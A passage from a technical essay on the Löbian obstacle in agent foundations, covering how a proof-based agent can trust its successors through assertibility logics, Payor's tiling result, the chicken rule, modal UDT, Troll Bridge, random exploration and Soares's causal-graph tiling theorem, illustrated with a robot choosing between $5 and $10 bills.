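Another case concerns statements about all numbers, like the one the parent needs about all envelopes. The machine might prove that, for every n, A(n) has a proof, but not that A(n) is true for every n. Let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1" in the machine's proof system. If n encodes no such proof, a finite check proves A(n). If n does encode one, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). The system can carry out this argument, so it proves that every A(n) has a proof. If it could then conclude that every A(n) is true, it would have proved its own consistency.

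Ignoring the □ signs is no better. Peano Arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. Without the □, this becomes "if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it is inconsistent", which is false.

Weaver's solution adds a second notion, assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. His axioms allow the step from A to "A is assertible", and from "each A(n) is assertible" to "it is assertible that every A(n) is true". They don't allow the step from "A is assertible" back to A. Adding that step as an axiom would mean assuming that every justification is sound, including those that rely on the axiom itself. Weaver also doesn't assume the law of excluded middle (that either A or not-A holds) for sentences about assertibility.

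The resulting system proves that all of its own theorems are assertible. This resolves awkward cases such as "A or □A", from which the machine can derive "A is assertible" whichever half is true. The parent of T can likewise prove that G is assertible if it installs T, so it can approve T if its rule accepts this proof in place of a proof of G.

The drawback is that the parent still cannot prove G. It can show that "T leaves the envelope marked 'return 5'" is assertible, but not that T leaves the envelope. Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. This gives someone outside the system a good reason to accept the new rule, but the parent cannot rely on it because it would first have to prove that its own arithmetic is sound.

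### Giving up a step of Löb's proof

One could also try to stop Löb's theorem from being provable at all. The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Such sentences exist for the same reason that programs can refer to their own code. The system then argues as follows:

```
1.   □φ → φ                    (the assumption)
2.   ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)              (the choice of ψ)
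3.   □ψ → □(□ψ → φ)            (from 2)
4.   □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ)           (from 3, since □ distributes over →)
5.   □ψ → □□ψ                  (what is provable is provably provable)
6.   □ψ → □φ                   (from 4 and 5)
7.   □ψ → φ                    (from 6 and 1)
8.   ψ                         (from 7 and 2)
9.   □ψ                        (line 8 is a proof of ψ)
10.  φ                         (from 7 and 9)
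```

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, identifies four ingredients: a self-referential sentence like ψ, the distribution of □ over →, the step in line 5, and the rule that whatever one has proved counts as provable. He reads □ as "the agent knows". The standard logics of knowledge have all four ingredients if the agent can think about self-referential sentences. They also contain line 1 as an axiom, because one can only know what is true. It follows that the agent knows every sentence, including false ones. The standard logic of belief replaces line 1 with the requirement that the agent never believes a contradiction, and Ahrenbach derives from this that the agent does believe one.

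One of these assumptions has to be dropped. Ahrenbach keeps self-reference because people can reason about self-referential sentences, and he leaves for future work the option of dropping the assumption that whatever is known is true. Distribution and the rule about proved sentences belong to every logic of the usual kind. That leaves line 5 as the natural one to drop. For knowledge, it means that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it, and it is plausible that real agents sometimes fail to do this. Ahrenbach offers two combined logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle.

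These logics are less useful to a parent that acts on formal proofs. Peano Arithmetic proves line 5 because checking a proof is an ordinary calculation, and the parent cannot drop a theorem of its own system. It would need a standard for action other than provability, and a way to establish that a successor meets that standard.

### Proving that a proof will exist

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) keeps ordinary provability and changes the definition of a good successor. It adapts a problem posed by Slepnev. A program either receives an offer of chocolate or sees another program's source code and must say whether it accepts that program as its successor. We want it to take the chocolate and to accept a broad range of successors, but no chain of successors should lead to a program that refuses chocolate.

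The first attempt uses the goal-proving criterion directly:

```
good(X):   in every finite chain that starts with X, and in which each
           program accepts the next, every program takes the chocolate

Bot:       take the chocolate; accept Y if there is a proof of good(Y)
```

Bot is good if its proof system is sound. But to accept a copy of itself, it would need to prove good(Bot), which requires proving □good(Y) → good(Y) for every program Y. If Y refuses chocolate, good(Y) is plainly false. Bot then cannot prove the implication, like the parent with the envelope marked "return 5", so it rejects its own copy.

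Payor suspects that the trouble comes from asking one proof of fixed length to vouch for all future proofs of any length. He asks instead for a proof that, whenever a new successor comes along, there will be a proof that it is safe:

```
good*(X):  X takes the chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts
           there is a proof of good*(Y)

Bot*:      take the chocolate; accept Y if there is a proof of good*(Y)
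```

To accept a copy of itself, Bot* has to prove good*(Bot*). It can prove this because it takes the chocolate and its code accepts a program Y only if there is a proof of good*(Y). Bot* therefore tiles. It also accepts the original Bot and every program that Bot would have accepted.

The definition of good* refers to itself, so a commenter worried that it might have many solutions and that Bot* would then trust exact copies of itself but not variants built on a different solution. The commenter withdrew the objection after noticing that all the solutions are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem.

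In the envelope example, the parent can easily prove that for every envelope T takes, there is a proof that the envelope contains at least $7, since T's code requires one. If the parent treats this as the goal, it can install T. The drawback is that the parent has replaced φ(e) with □φ(e), and only someone who trusts the proof system can infer φ(e) from □φ(e). Payor acknowledges that good*(X) implies good(X) only on the assumption that the system is sound. The parent's designer makes that assumption when choosing the rule, and the parent doesn't prove it. Soares's tiling proof for causal graphs also requires the parent to be confident that its successor's verifier is sound.

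Payor calls the method brittle and says that someone had suggested it 13 years earlier. It works because the successor happens to search for proofs exactly where the new definition requires one. Bot* rejects a program that searches only for a proof that a proof of good*(Y) exists, even though that program would be just as safe if the system is sound. To accept it, Bot* would have to infer "a proof exists" from "it is provable that a proof exists", which again requires trusting its own system.

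An earlier solution, in Slepnev's *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, has the program compare a successor with itself. Say that a program loses in one step if it refuses the chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a successor that loses in one, and so on. Program X accepts Y if Peano Arithmetic proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. X obviously cannot lose in fewer steps than itself, so it accepts its own copy. It also never loses:

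- X takes the chocolate, so it cannot lose in one step.
- Any Y it accepts cannot lose in fewer steps than X, so Y cannot lose in one step either.
- X therefore cannot lose in two steps, and neither can Y, and so on for every number of steps.

Each move from X to Y relies on Peano Arithmetic being sound. Slepnev's program can therefore approve successors as capable as itself, but the guarantee that none of them will refuse the chocolate comes from outside Peano Arithmetic.

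### Expected value instead of proof

Perhaps the parent shouldn't insist on proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers an estimator that revises its estimates in response to arguments short of proof. If the estimator trusted itself, it would change its estimate for a claim after learning that a good argument for the claim exists, even without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule out this kind of self-trust, but the paper adds that investigating the idea properly would require a much clearer picture of how such an estimator would work.

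A commenter on Payor's post suggested accepting successors that are very likely to be safe. If the chance that a chain goes wrong is 1% in the first generation and halves in each later one, the total risk is at most 2%, however long the chain. Payor replied by asking why one should trust the probabilities. A parent that assigns 99% to "T takes only good envelopes" needs some reason to trust that figure. He suspects that logic could achieve whatever probability can achieve here, once the missing pieces are found.

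Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, has lost interest in the proof-based approach. He thinks that probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that their solutions look less suspicious than the ones needed to get around Löb's theorem. He also considers maximizing expected value a better model of how agents behave than proving that every action is safe. He would prefer to prove properties of the whole system under reasonable assumptions, then check what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

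In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They also sketch tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up meant to weaken their assumptions, describes the main theorem as requiring logical omniscience (certainty about every logical truth).

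Demski's preference makes sense for the two bills. A parent that maximizes expected value needs no threshold, so nobody has to know in advance that 7 is a good one and 4 is not. But it again has to assign a value to every option, including the ones it rejects, which P3 never had to do.

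## Preventing proofs about which action will be taken

M, the successor that compared the bills by proof, left the $10 after proving that if it takes the $10, then U = 1. M can also prove from the rules of the game that if it takes the $10, then U = 10. U cannot be both 1 and 10, so the two theorems together prove that M does not take the $10. In this game, proving a false value for any option leads to a proof that the agent leaves that option. So if the agent's system can never prove that the agent leaves a particular option, the system cannot prove a false value for an option either.

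The chicken rule keeps an agent's own proof system from proving which action the agent will take. Under the rule, the agent immediately takes any action it proves it will not take. Benson-Tilsen credits the rule to Vladimir Nesov. Slepnev (2011) calls it "playing chicken with the universe" in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

### How the rule works

One example is a successor that follows the rule and reasons in Peano Arithmetic (PA), with an oracle that tells it whether PA proves a given sentence.

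```
K():  1. for each bill b, starting with the $10:
             if PA proves "K() ≠ b":   return b at once
      2. for each bill b:
             find a number u for which PA proves "K() = b → U = u"
      3. return the bill with the highest u
```

Step 1 looks reckless, because a proof that K leaves the $5 could make K take the $5. If PA is sound, this never happens:

```
1.  Suppose PA proves "K() ≠ b" for at least one bill b.
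2.  K returns the first such bill on its list.          (step 1 of K)
3.  PA has therefore proved that K does not return a bill that K returns.
4.  PA has proved something false, so it is not sound.
```

Therefore, if PA is sound, it proves neither "K() ≠ 5" nor "K() ≠ 10". It proves that taking the $5 gives 5 and that taking the $10 gives 10, since both follow from the rules of the game without facts about K. If it also proved that taking the $10 gives 1, it would prove "K() ≠ 10", which we have just ruled out. K therefore finds only the correct values and takes the $10.

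Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or take it along with a second box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. In Slepnev's program for this world, the predictor runs the agent, so the agent's code runs once to fill the boxes and once to choose. PA proves that taking one box gives 1,000,000 and taking both gives 1,000, and the agent takes only the closed box. The agent doesn't need to be told where its code appears in the world, so the rule also covers the case in which someone runs an agent in advance and lays out the bills accordingly.

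### What Slepnev's two versions assume

No computer can run K as written, because no program can decide in general whether PA proves a sentence. Slepnev used the oracle instead of a proof search because any limit on proof length would be arbitrary, and a search without a limit may stop at a spurious proof before it reaches the genuine one.

The oracle version also assumes that PA is sound and that it proves some value for every action. In games against a different program, PA can fail to prove a value for some action, in which case Slepnev instructs the agent to "break down and cry". *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (cousin_it is Slepnev's forum name) identifies a less obvious assumption, that the agent can always decide which of two utilities is larger.

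Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* does without the oracle. Applied to the bills, it looks like this:

```
K2():  1. go through proofs until there is at least one of the form
              "K2() = b → U = u" for each bill b
          let L be the length of the longest one found
       2. search all proofs shorter than f(L), for example 10^L
              if one of them proves "K2() ≠ b":   return b
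       3. otherwise:   return the bill with the highest u
```

Suppose step 1 finds a spurious proof that the $10 is worth 1. Combining it with the genuine proof that the $10 is worth 10 gives a slightly longer proof that "K2() ≠ 10". If that proof is shorter than f(L), K2 finds it and takes the $10, which makes the proved statement false. This can't happen if PA is sound, so a spurious proof can mislead K2 only if the genuine proof is enormously longer. If L is 50, the genuine proof would need around 10^50 symbols. K2 still needs PA to be sound, and it runs forever if some option has no provable value.

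The chicken rule can also fail when a search looks at only some proofs. In the comments under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant notes that the rule was designed for systems that contain every consequence of what they prove. A theorem prover that works haphazardly might miss "I take the $5" but find "I take the $5, and 1 + 1 = 2". It could then use the longer sentence in a spurious argument without triggering the rule.

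### Building the rule into a successor

A parent gets $10 if it installs K and $5 if it installs M, so the rule is worth having. It is less clear whether the rule helps the parent judge K by the bill K leaves.

This does help if the parent reasons in PA. The parent cannot prove "K() ≠ 5", so it cannot give K's $5 an arbitrary value, whereas it could with S10's. The only value it can prove is 5.

But if the parent uses the stronger system PA₁, in which it can rely on PA being sound, it can repeat the argument above and conclude that K() = 10. It can then prove "K() = 5 → U = 1,000,000", and its conditionals are as vacuous as they were for S10. Readers of Slepnev's oracle post worked out that, for an agent with two actions, the parent needs only the weaker assumption that PA is consistent and stays consistent when its own consistency is added as an axiom.

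This is awkward for a parent that wants to trust its successor, because the parent needs confidence in PA to approve K, and that confidence also lets it deduce what K does.

K2's output is even easier to predict. K2 uses no oracle, so when it halts, a trace of its run gives a proof of its output in PA. The rule only ensures that this proof is too long for K2 to find in step 2. A parent with a faster computer can run K2 and see its output.

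The rule is also easy to remove by mistake. A parent that uses PA₁ can prove that step 1 of K never fires, and might delete it to save time. The resulting program's proofs would be about itself, not K, and it could take the $5, depending on the order of its search. K cannot make this mistake by reasoning in PA, because a proof that step 1 never fires would show that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent. Benson-Tilsen objects that an agent with the rule seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and leaves open whether it would delete the rule if given the chance.

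### What another agent would have obtained

Fallenstein's post *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes first-person from third-person counterfactuals. An agent uses a first-person counterfactual when it decides whether to take an action by asking what would happen if it did. It uses a third-person counterfactual when it asks whether another agent should have acted differently, as the parent does in its question about S5 and the $10.

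Fallenstein proposes a definition for such questions. For an agent A, action a leads to outcome u if both of these hold:

```
(i)    PA proves "A takes a → the outcome is u"
(ii)   PA does not prove "A does not take a"
```

Condition (ii) screens out vacuous conditionals. The definition can give a definite answer or fail in one of two ways:

| Question | What PA proves | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What if K took the $5? | the value 5, and no proof that K leaves the bill | 5 |
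| What if S5 took the $10? | that S5 leaves the bill | none: not enough counterfactuals |
| What if an agent took an action that pays only if PA is consistent? | possibly no value at all | none: ambiguous counterfactuals |

This definition improves on the search whose result for S10 depended on the order of the bills, because it gives no answer instead of a wrong one. But it gives no answer for S5 or S10, the successors the parent understands best. If we replaced PA with PA₁ in the definition, it would give no answer for K's $5 either.

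### When modal UDT does as well as any agent

Fallenstein's definition grew out of work on modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory stated in provability logic. The agent uses an oracle to apply the best-to-worst search to itself, and takes the first action for which PA proves "I take this action → this outcome".

Modal UDT has no separate chicken step, but its search order has a similar effect, because a proof that the agent rejects an action would count in that action's favour. Benson-Tilsen shows that the kind of agent he studies needs a similar effect. If it knows only its actions and the possible outcomes, it can guarantee the best result only by starting every search at a value no outcome exceeds. With any lower starting value, it misses the best action in some simple problem.

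Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares proved an optimality result for this design. In its modal form, the result covers problems where PA can prove that the outcome depends only on the agent's action, not on its code. For every such problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT using PA with φ as an extra axiom does as well as any agent could.

The proof takes φ to be a list of each action's actual outcome. With this list, the system proves that the best action leads to the best attainable outcome, so the search stops there at the latest. The search cannot stop earlier at a better outcome, because the system is sound and the agent would then obtain an outcome that no agent can.

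A designer who already had the list would have little need for the agent. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that a strong enough statement of consistency can replace the list. It adds that the result should also hold for modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

The result compares the agent with other agents that someone could have put in its place. Fallenstein calls this a physical counterfactual, in contrast to the logical one about the same agent acting differently. The two can give different answers. For any decision procedure, a game can pay $5 to agents that act as the procedure does in that game and $10 to agents that act differently. A program that takes the other action gets $10, so the procedure looks like a poor choice. But if the procedure itself had acted differently, the game would still have paid it $5. A parent choosing what to install should use the physical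 comparison, because it can install the other program.

The game also shows why φ must vary with the problem, since every fixed version of modal UDT gets only $5 in some game like this one. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers an agent that moves to a stronger system at each stage of its search, where each system adds the assumption that the previous one is consistent. Going further up the same sequence doesn't always let an observer predict this agent. In environments that do predict the agent, a program that always takes the same action can outperform it. So although a parent can deduce K's output, it can't always deduce the output of a successor that reasons about proofs.

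### Supposing an action that PA cannot rule out

Condition (ii) guarantees that PA has not refuted the supposition. It does not guarantee that the supposition is a sensible one. Fallenstein tested this with a changed version of the two bills:

```
take the $5:     U = 5
take the $10:    U = 0    if PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10
                 U = 10   otherwise
```

Let W be modal UDT playing this game, trying the $10 before the $5 at each outcome. We would expect W to take the $10. If it does, and PA is sound, then PA cannot prove that it doesn't, so the bill pays 10. But let X be the sentence "W takes the $10 → U = 0".

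```
1.  Suppose PA proves X, and suppose that W takes the $10.
2.  PA proves "W takes the $5 → U = 5", so the search stops there at the latest.
3.  W must therefore have found a proof that the $10 gives 10 or 5.
4.  With the proof of X, this proves that W doesn't take the $10.
5.  By the rules of the game, U = 0.
6.  So if PA proves X, X is true.
```

By Löb's theorem, PA proves X, and W takes the $5. PA does not prove that W leaves the $10, because W would then have a proof that the $10 gives 10 and would take it. Both conditions of Fallenstein's definition hold, so by that definition, taking the $10 leads to 0 and W has chosen optimally. S10 gets $10 in the same game.

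The axioms of PA hold for the ordinary numbers and also for some structures that contain extra "numbers". In some of these structures, an extra number passes for the code of a proof that doesn't exist. Fallenstein describes such structures as the impossible possible worlds in which the agent evaluates its actions. W takes the $10 only in worlds that contain a supposed proof that it doesn't, and in those worlds the game pays 0. The agent therefore gets a definite value for the $10, but that value depends on a supposed proof that doesn't exist in our world.

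The game is arguably unfair, since it pays according to what PA proves about the agent and not just what the agent does, and the optimality result does not cover such games. The example is still a problem for the definition, which was supposed to fail visibly when it had no good answer. A stronger system would help W in this game, but the designer could then refer to that system instead of PA.

### Troll Bridge

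Abram Demski's Troll Bridge problem raises a similar difficulty without mentioning proofs about the agent. A troll guards a bridge and blows it up under anyone who crosses if PA is inconsistent:

```
stay:     U = 0
cross:    U = 10    if PA is consistent
          U = −10   if PA is inconsistent
```

PA is consistent, so crossing is safe. Its payoffs resemble those in the counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture, and one might hope that the chicken rule would help. Let an agent follow the same three steps as K, checking "cross" first in step 1. PA can reason as follows:

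```
1.  Suppose the agent crosses. It does so in step 1 or in step 3.
2.  In step 1, PA has proved that the agent doesn't cross. PA can verify
    that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent crosses.
    PA is inconsistent.
3.  In step 3, PA has proved "the agent crosses → U = 10", and so
    "the agent crosses → PA is consistent".
4.  PA also proves "PA is inconsistent → the agent crosses", because an
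    inconsistent PA proves everything and so triggers step 1.
5.  From 3 and 4, PA proves its own consistency.
    By Gödel's theorem, it is inconsistent.
6.  In both cases, the troll blows up the bridge and U = −10.
```

PA therefore proves "the agent crosses → U = −10", so the agent stays. Line 4 depends on the chicken rule, which links crossing to the inconsistency of PA.

The result depends on the order in which the agent checks its actions, which should not matter. If the agent checks "stay" first, it stays if PA is inconsistent. PA can then prove that the agent crosses only if PA is consistent, and hence that crossing gives 10. This agent therefore crosses and gets 10, although the bridge is unchanged. Its reason for crossing has no more to do with the bridge than the other agent's reason for staying.

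This game is fair because the payoff depends only on whether the agent crosses and on a fixed fact about arithmetic. The optimality result therefore applies. If modal UDT uses PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, it proves that crossing gives 10, and it crosses. This works for a designer who knows which system the troll checks. If the troll checks the stronger system instead, the designer needs one that is stronger still.

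Another reply is to accept that the agent should stay. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that an agent's counterfactual expectation for an action should equal its expectation conditional on taking that action. Otherwise, someone can offer the agent a Dutch book, a set of bets it would accept that together guarantee a loss. By this standard, an agent that is certain of "I cross → U = −10" is right to expect −10 from crossing. Staying may therefore be rational for the agent, but its parent could have collected 10 by installing a program that just crosses.

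### Exploring at random

An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem when it becomes certain that it won't take an action, because it cannot condition on an event of probability zero. It could adapt the chicken rule by taking any action to which it assigns probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in a framework due to Paul Christiano, this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number.

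Exploration is a simpler solution. The successor takes a random action with some small probability ε, so every action has a positive probability. If it chooses between the $5 and the $10 with equal probability when it explores, and takes the $10 otherwise, it earns 10 − 2.5ε dollars on average. With ε at 1%, that is $9.975, only 2.5 cents less than it would earn by always taking the $10.

Exploration does more harm when a mistake is permanent. Suppose that one of two buttons destroys the robot. A robot that explores 1% of the time, choosing each button with equal probability, has a 99.3% chance of destroying itself within 1,000 rounds. In the comments under *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant raises this objection against a reader who thought that a negligible amount of uncertainty would solve the five-and-ten problem. He adds that the agent has to actually explore, because uncertainty about an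 action it never takes would be unjustified. The agent could explore extremely rarely and learn from simulations in which its random bits came out differently, but then it has to assume that its environment isn't also learning from those simulations.

An action can also have different results when an agent explores it than when the agent chooses it. In Garrabrant's example, an agent and a predictor each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins if they match. The predictor knows the agent's probability of choosing heads, but not which side it will choose. It picks heads if this probability is below one half and tails otherwise. An agent that chooses heads 99% of the time wins only when it explores tails. If it concludes that tails is better and switches to tails 99% of the time, the predictor switches to heads, and the agent again wins 1% of the time. It would win half the time by choosing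 each side with equal probability.

A troll could exploit the same difference by blowing up the bridge only when an agent crosses while exploring. Every exploratory crossing would then end badly, so the agent would learn not to cross, even though a deliberate crossing would have been safe.

When a parent reasons about its successor, the successor's exploration also has to be truly random. If the successor gets its "random" bits from the digits of √2, it is as deterministic as D(n), and a parent that computes those digits knows when the successor will explore and which bill it will take. Garrabrant argues that an agent with a true source of randomness that affects nothing else effectively has a causal counterfactual, because conditioning on the random bits is like intervening from outside to change what the agent does.

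## Setting the successor's action in a causal graph

A parent can assign a value to an action its successor never takes, even if the successor has no random bits. It can represent the successor as a node in a causal graph and set that node directly, as do(bill := 10) did for S5. *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, by Soares, uses such interventions in a theorem that gives conditions under which a parent with a fallback can prove that it is safe to install a successor with its own fallback.

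Suppose a shop will take the robot back for $4, and the parent's fallback is to return it. The parent could instead install a program, V, and leave the robot in front of the two bills. A lamp beside them shows green if the $10 bill is genuine and red if it is a worthless counterfeit, and the two colours are equally likely. V's fallback is to take the $5.

```
V(lamp):  a suggester proposes a bill, together with a proof
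          if the proof is valid and shows that this bill is worth
              at least as much as the $5:   take the proposed bill
          otherwise:                        take the $5
```

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, introduced this design and called it the suggester-verifier architecture. The suggester may be very clever, but nobody has to trust it, because the verifier checks every proof before V acts. If the suggester finds nothing, V still has its fallback. For an agent more powerful than this robot, they propose "do nothing" as a fallback, since it is at least unlikely to destroy the world. The parent has the same design as V, so it also needs a proof before it does anything other than return the robot.

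### What the parent has to prove

In Soares's graph, an agent is a node whose value is a deterministic function of the nodes that point to it. A is the parent's action, O is what the parent observes, A′ is the successor's action and O′ is what the successor observes.

```
O  →  A  →  A′  →  U
             ↑
             O′
```

The parent can build a successor if its action can determine which function A′ computes. Installing V makes A′ = V(O′).

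Let fb be the parent's fallback policy. After observing o, the parent takes an action a only if it has a proof of this inequality:

```
E[U | O = o, do(A := a)]   ≥   E[U | O = o, do(A := fb(o))]
```

E stands for expected value, so the parent must prove that taking action a is worth at least as much, on average, as its fallback. If the suggester in V works well, V takes the $10 on green and the $5 on red. This averages $7.50, so the inequality is true because 7.5 is more than 4. But the parent may be unable to calculate this average, because it may not know which proofs V's suggester will find. It needs an argument that holds whichever proofs the suggester finds.

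Soares's argument has four conditions. Below, E_V and P_V denote expected value and probability given that the parent has observed o and installed V. V's fallback policy is fb′, and its verifier uses the proof system T′.

```
Departure:      for every o′, either V(o′) = fb′(o′), or T′ proves
                E_V[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := V(o′))]
                    ≥  E_V[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := fb′(o′))]

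Fallback:       E_V[U | do(A′ := fb′(O′))]  ≥  E[U | O = o, do(A := fb(o))]

Trust:          whatever T′ proves is true

Installation:   P_V[A′ = V(O′)] = 1
```

The parent must be able to prove these conditions in its own system, T. It can prove the departure condition from V's code, since V takes a proposed bill only after checking the proof. Soares notes that the successor may differ in design from the parent as long as it meets this condition. The fallback condition holds because taking the $5 is worth 5 and returning the robot is worth 4. The trust condition runs into the Löbian obstacle if T′ is the parent's own system, so V has to use a weaker system. The installation condition requires the robot to behave as V with certainty.

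### The proof

The proof is a chain from the value of installing V to the value of the parent's fallback. Asterisks mark the values that depend on setting A′ to an action V may not take. The right-hand column gives the numbers for the robot.

```
1.  E_V[U]  =  E_V[U | do(A′ := V(O′))]                            7.5

2.          =  Σ P_V(o′) · E_V[U | o′, do(A′ := V(o′))]            ½·10 + ½·5

3.          ≥  Σ P_V(o′) · E_V[U | o′, do(A′ := fb′(o′))]     *    ½·5 + ½·5

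4.          =  E_V[U | do(A′ := fb′(O′))]                     *    5

5.          ≥  E[U | O = o, do(A := fb(o))]                        4
```

Line 1 uses the installation condition. If A′ is certain to equal V(O′), intervening to set A′ to V(O′) changes nothing. Line 2 splits the value by the colour of the lamp.

Line 3 compares V with its fallback, one colour at a time. On red, V takes the $5, so the two values are equal. On green, V takes the $10, so by the departure condition T′ proves that this is at least as good as setting A′ to the $5. The trust condition lets the parent conclude that the comparison is true. (Soares assumes finitely many observations and actions so that he can number them and apply the trust condition to statements about numbers.) Line 4 combines the two colours, and line 5 is the fallback condition.

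On green, lines 3 and 4 assign a value to the robot taking the $5, even though V takes the $10. This value is on the right side of the departure condition and the left side of the fallback condition. It does not appear in the conclusion, which compares only the parent's actions.

### Why the marked values are not vacuous

A causal graph comes with an equation for each node. An intervention replaces one of them:

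```
                    before                     after do(A′ := 5)

lamp                O′ = green                 O′ = green
successor's bill    A′ = V(O′)                 A′ = 5
utility             U = value of bill A′       U = value of bill A′
```

The statement "V(green) = 10" is true in both columns. In the right-hand column it doesn't affect U, because that column lacks the equation connecting V to the robot's hand. Nothing there contradicts A′ = 5, so U must be 5.

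A material conditional would keep the equation and add a false supposition. With the intervention, even a parent that has proved V(green) = 10 gets only 5, which is an advantage over the chicken rule.

Call the marked value b. The parent learns from V's proof that installing V is worth at least b, and from the fallback condition that b is at least 4, so installing V is worth at least 4. This holds even if b is wrong about what V would have got from its fallback, provided that V and the parent use the same number.

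Vacuous conditionals fail this test. V might prove that its fallback is worth 0, so that it leaves the $5 and takes the counterfeit, while the parent proves that the same fallback is worth 1,000,000 and approves V. Both proofs would be valid, and the parent would end up with nothing instead of the $4 from the shop. The graph prevents this by giving b a single value. That value may not be the one a designer would want, and if it is too low, V can still reject a good fallback.

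### When the installation may fail

Cosmic rays, hardware faults or other agents may stop the parent from programming the successor. Soares therefore replaces the fallback and installation conditions with a single inequality:

```
P(failure) · (value after failure)
    +  P(success) · E_V[U | do(A′ := fb′(O′))]
            ≥  E[U | O = o, do(A := fb(o))]
```

Suppose a failed installation leaves a robot that does nothing and that the shop won't take back, so failure is worth 0. V's fallback is worth 5 and the parent's is worth 4.

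| Chance of success | Value if V only used its fallback | At least 4? | Value with V's actual choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 | yes | 6.75 |
| 0.8 | 4 | yes | 6 |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | no | 5.625 |

At 0.75, the parent cannot use the theorem to approve V, although installing V would be worth more than returning the robot. The inequality doesn't count any improvement V's suggester may find. If the parent could trace V's choices, it could prove the 5.625 directly. Improving what happens after a failure also helps, since the inequality holds at 0.75 if a failed robot is worth at least $1.

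The calculation multiplies the chance of success by the average payoff over all circumstances, including those in which the installation fails. This is correct only if whatever decides the success of the installation has no other effect on the money. Suppose that a rival robot grabs the parts needed for the installation 10% of the time and otherwise takes both bills. The parent gets nothing in either case. But setting A′ to the $5 yields $5 in the 10% of cases when the bills are still there, or $0.50 on average. Multiplying this by the 0.9 chance of success gives $0.45 instead of the correct $0.

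Fallenstein and Soares had proved the same result earlier without a causal graph. They assume functions for the various expected values and require the parent to prove that the functions fit together. Soares translates between the two versions as follows:

| Fallenstein and Soares | Soares's causal graph |
|---|---|
| EU(o, a) | expected utility given O = o and do(A := a) |
| P′(∗) | chance that A′ differs from V(O′) |
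| EU′∗ | expected utility if A′ differs from V(O′) |
| P′(o′) | chance of o′ given that A′ = V(O′) |
| EU′(o′, a′) | expected utility given A′ = V(O′), O′ = o′ and do(A′ := a′) |

The symbol ∗ originally stood for a breakdown of the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, after which the successor no longer observes and acts in the usual way. The version with functions avoids the rival-robot error because it averages over the cases where the installation works, but it does not specify where the value of an untaken action comes from. Fallenstein and Soares ask the parent to assume "counterfactually" that the successor takes its fallback action, whether or not it does. The causal graph provides a way to evaluate that assumption.

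The last row of the table requires A′ to equal V(O′) but also sets A′ to a′. When O′ is green and a′ is the $5, the robot's bill would have to be both the $10 and the $5. The row makes sense only if "A′ = V(O′)" means that the installation had worked before the intervention. A separate node for the robot's program would remove the ambiguity. Successful installation would then mean that this node contains V, and the intervention would change only the bill.

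### Too much trust in the successor

The graph does not help with the trust condition. A system that takes the condition for itself as an axiom is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares point out that, by Löb's theorem, such a system would prove that every action the successor could take is at least as good as the fallback, which makes the fallback the worst of all policies. On red, the parent would wrongly conclude that the counterfeit is worth at least as much as the $5.

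They also describe the procrastination paradox, a failure that one can follow without the logic. An agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later with its code unchanged. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so doing nothing seems safe. Every later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

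An agent that uses ordinary set theory escapes the paradox because it can't trust its later self's proofs, so it falls back on pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring the paradox back. The paradox also depends on the "at least as much" in the target inequality, because waiting only has to tie with pressing. Requiring a strict improvement would make the agent press the button, but it would also prevent a parent from approving a successor exactly as good as its fallback.

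With the usual chain of weaker systems, a parent that starts seven levels above set theory can justify seven rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares describe a less restrictive arrangement, based on an earlier result of Fallenstein's. There is an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each can trust the next, but only on sentences of the form "for every number n, P(n)", where a computer can check P(n) for each n. "For every n, the AI does not destroy the world up to time n" has this form in a computable environment. A parent that adds up utilities over time, giving later ones less weight, can rewrite its target inequality in this form if the utilities and weights are computable. It can then approve an endless line of successors.

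The choice of fallback can also cause trouble. A Gödel machine, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. Its fallback is therefore another Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares observe that the machine cannot rule out that this fallback uses an inconsistent system. A verifier that uses an inconsistent system accepts any policy, and might by luck accept the best one. The machine therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than its fallback. The parent with the robot avoids this problem because the shop pays exactly $4.

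### A world with a known graph

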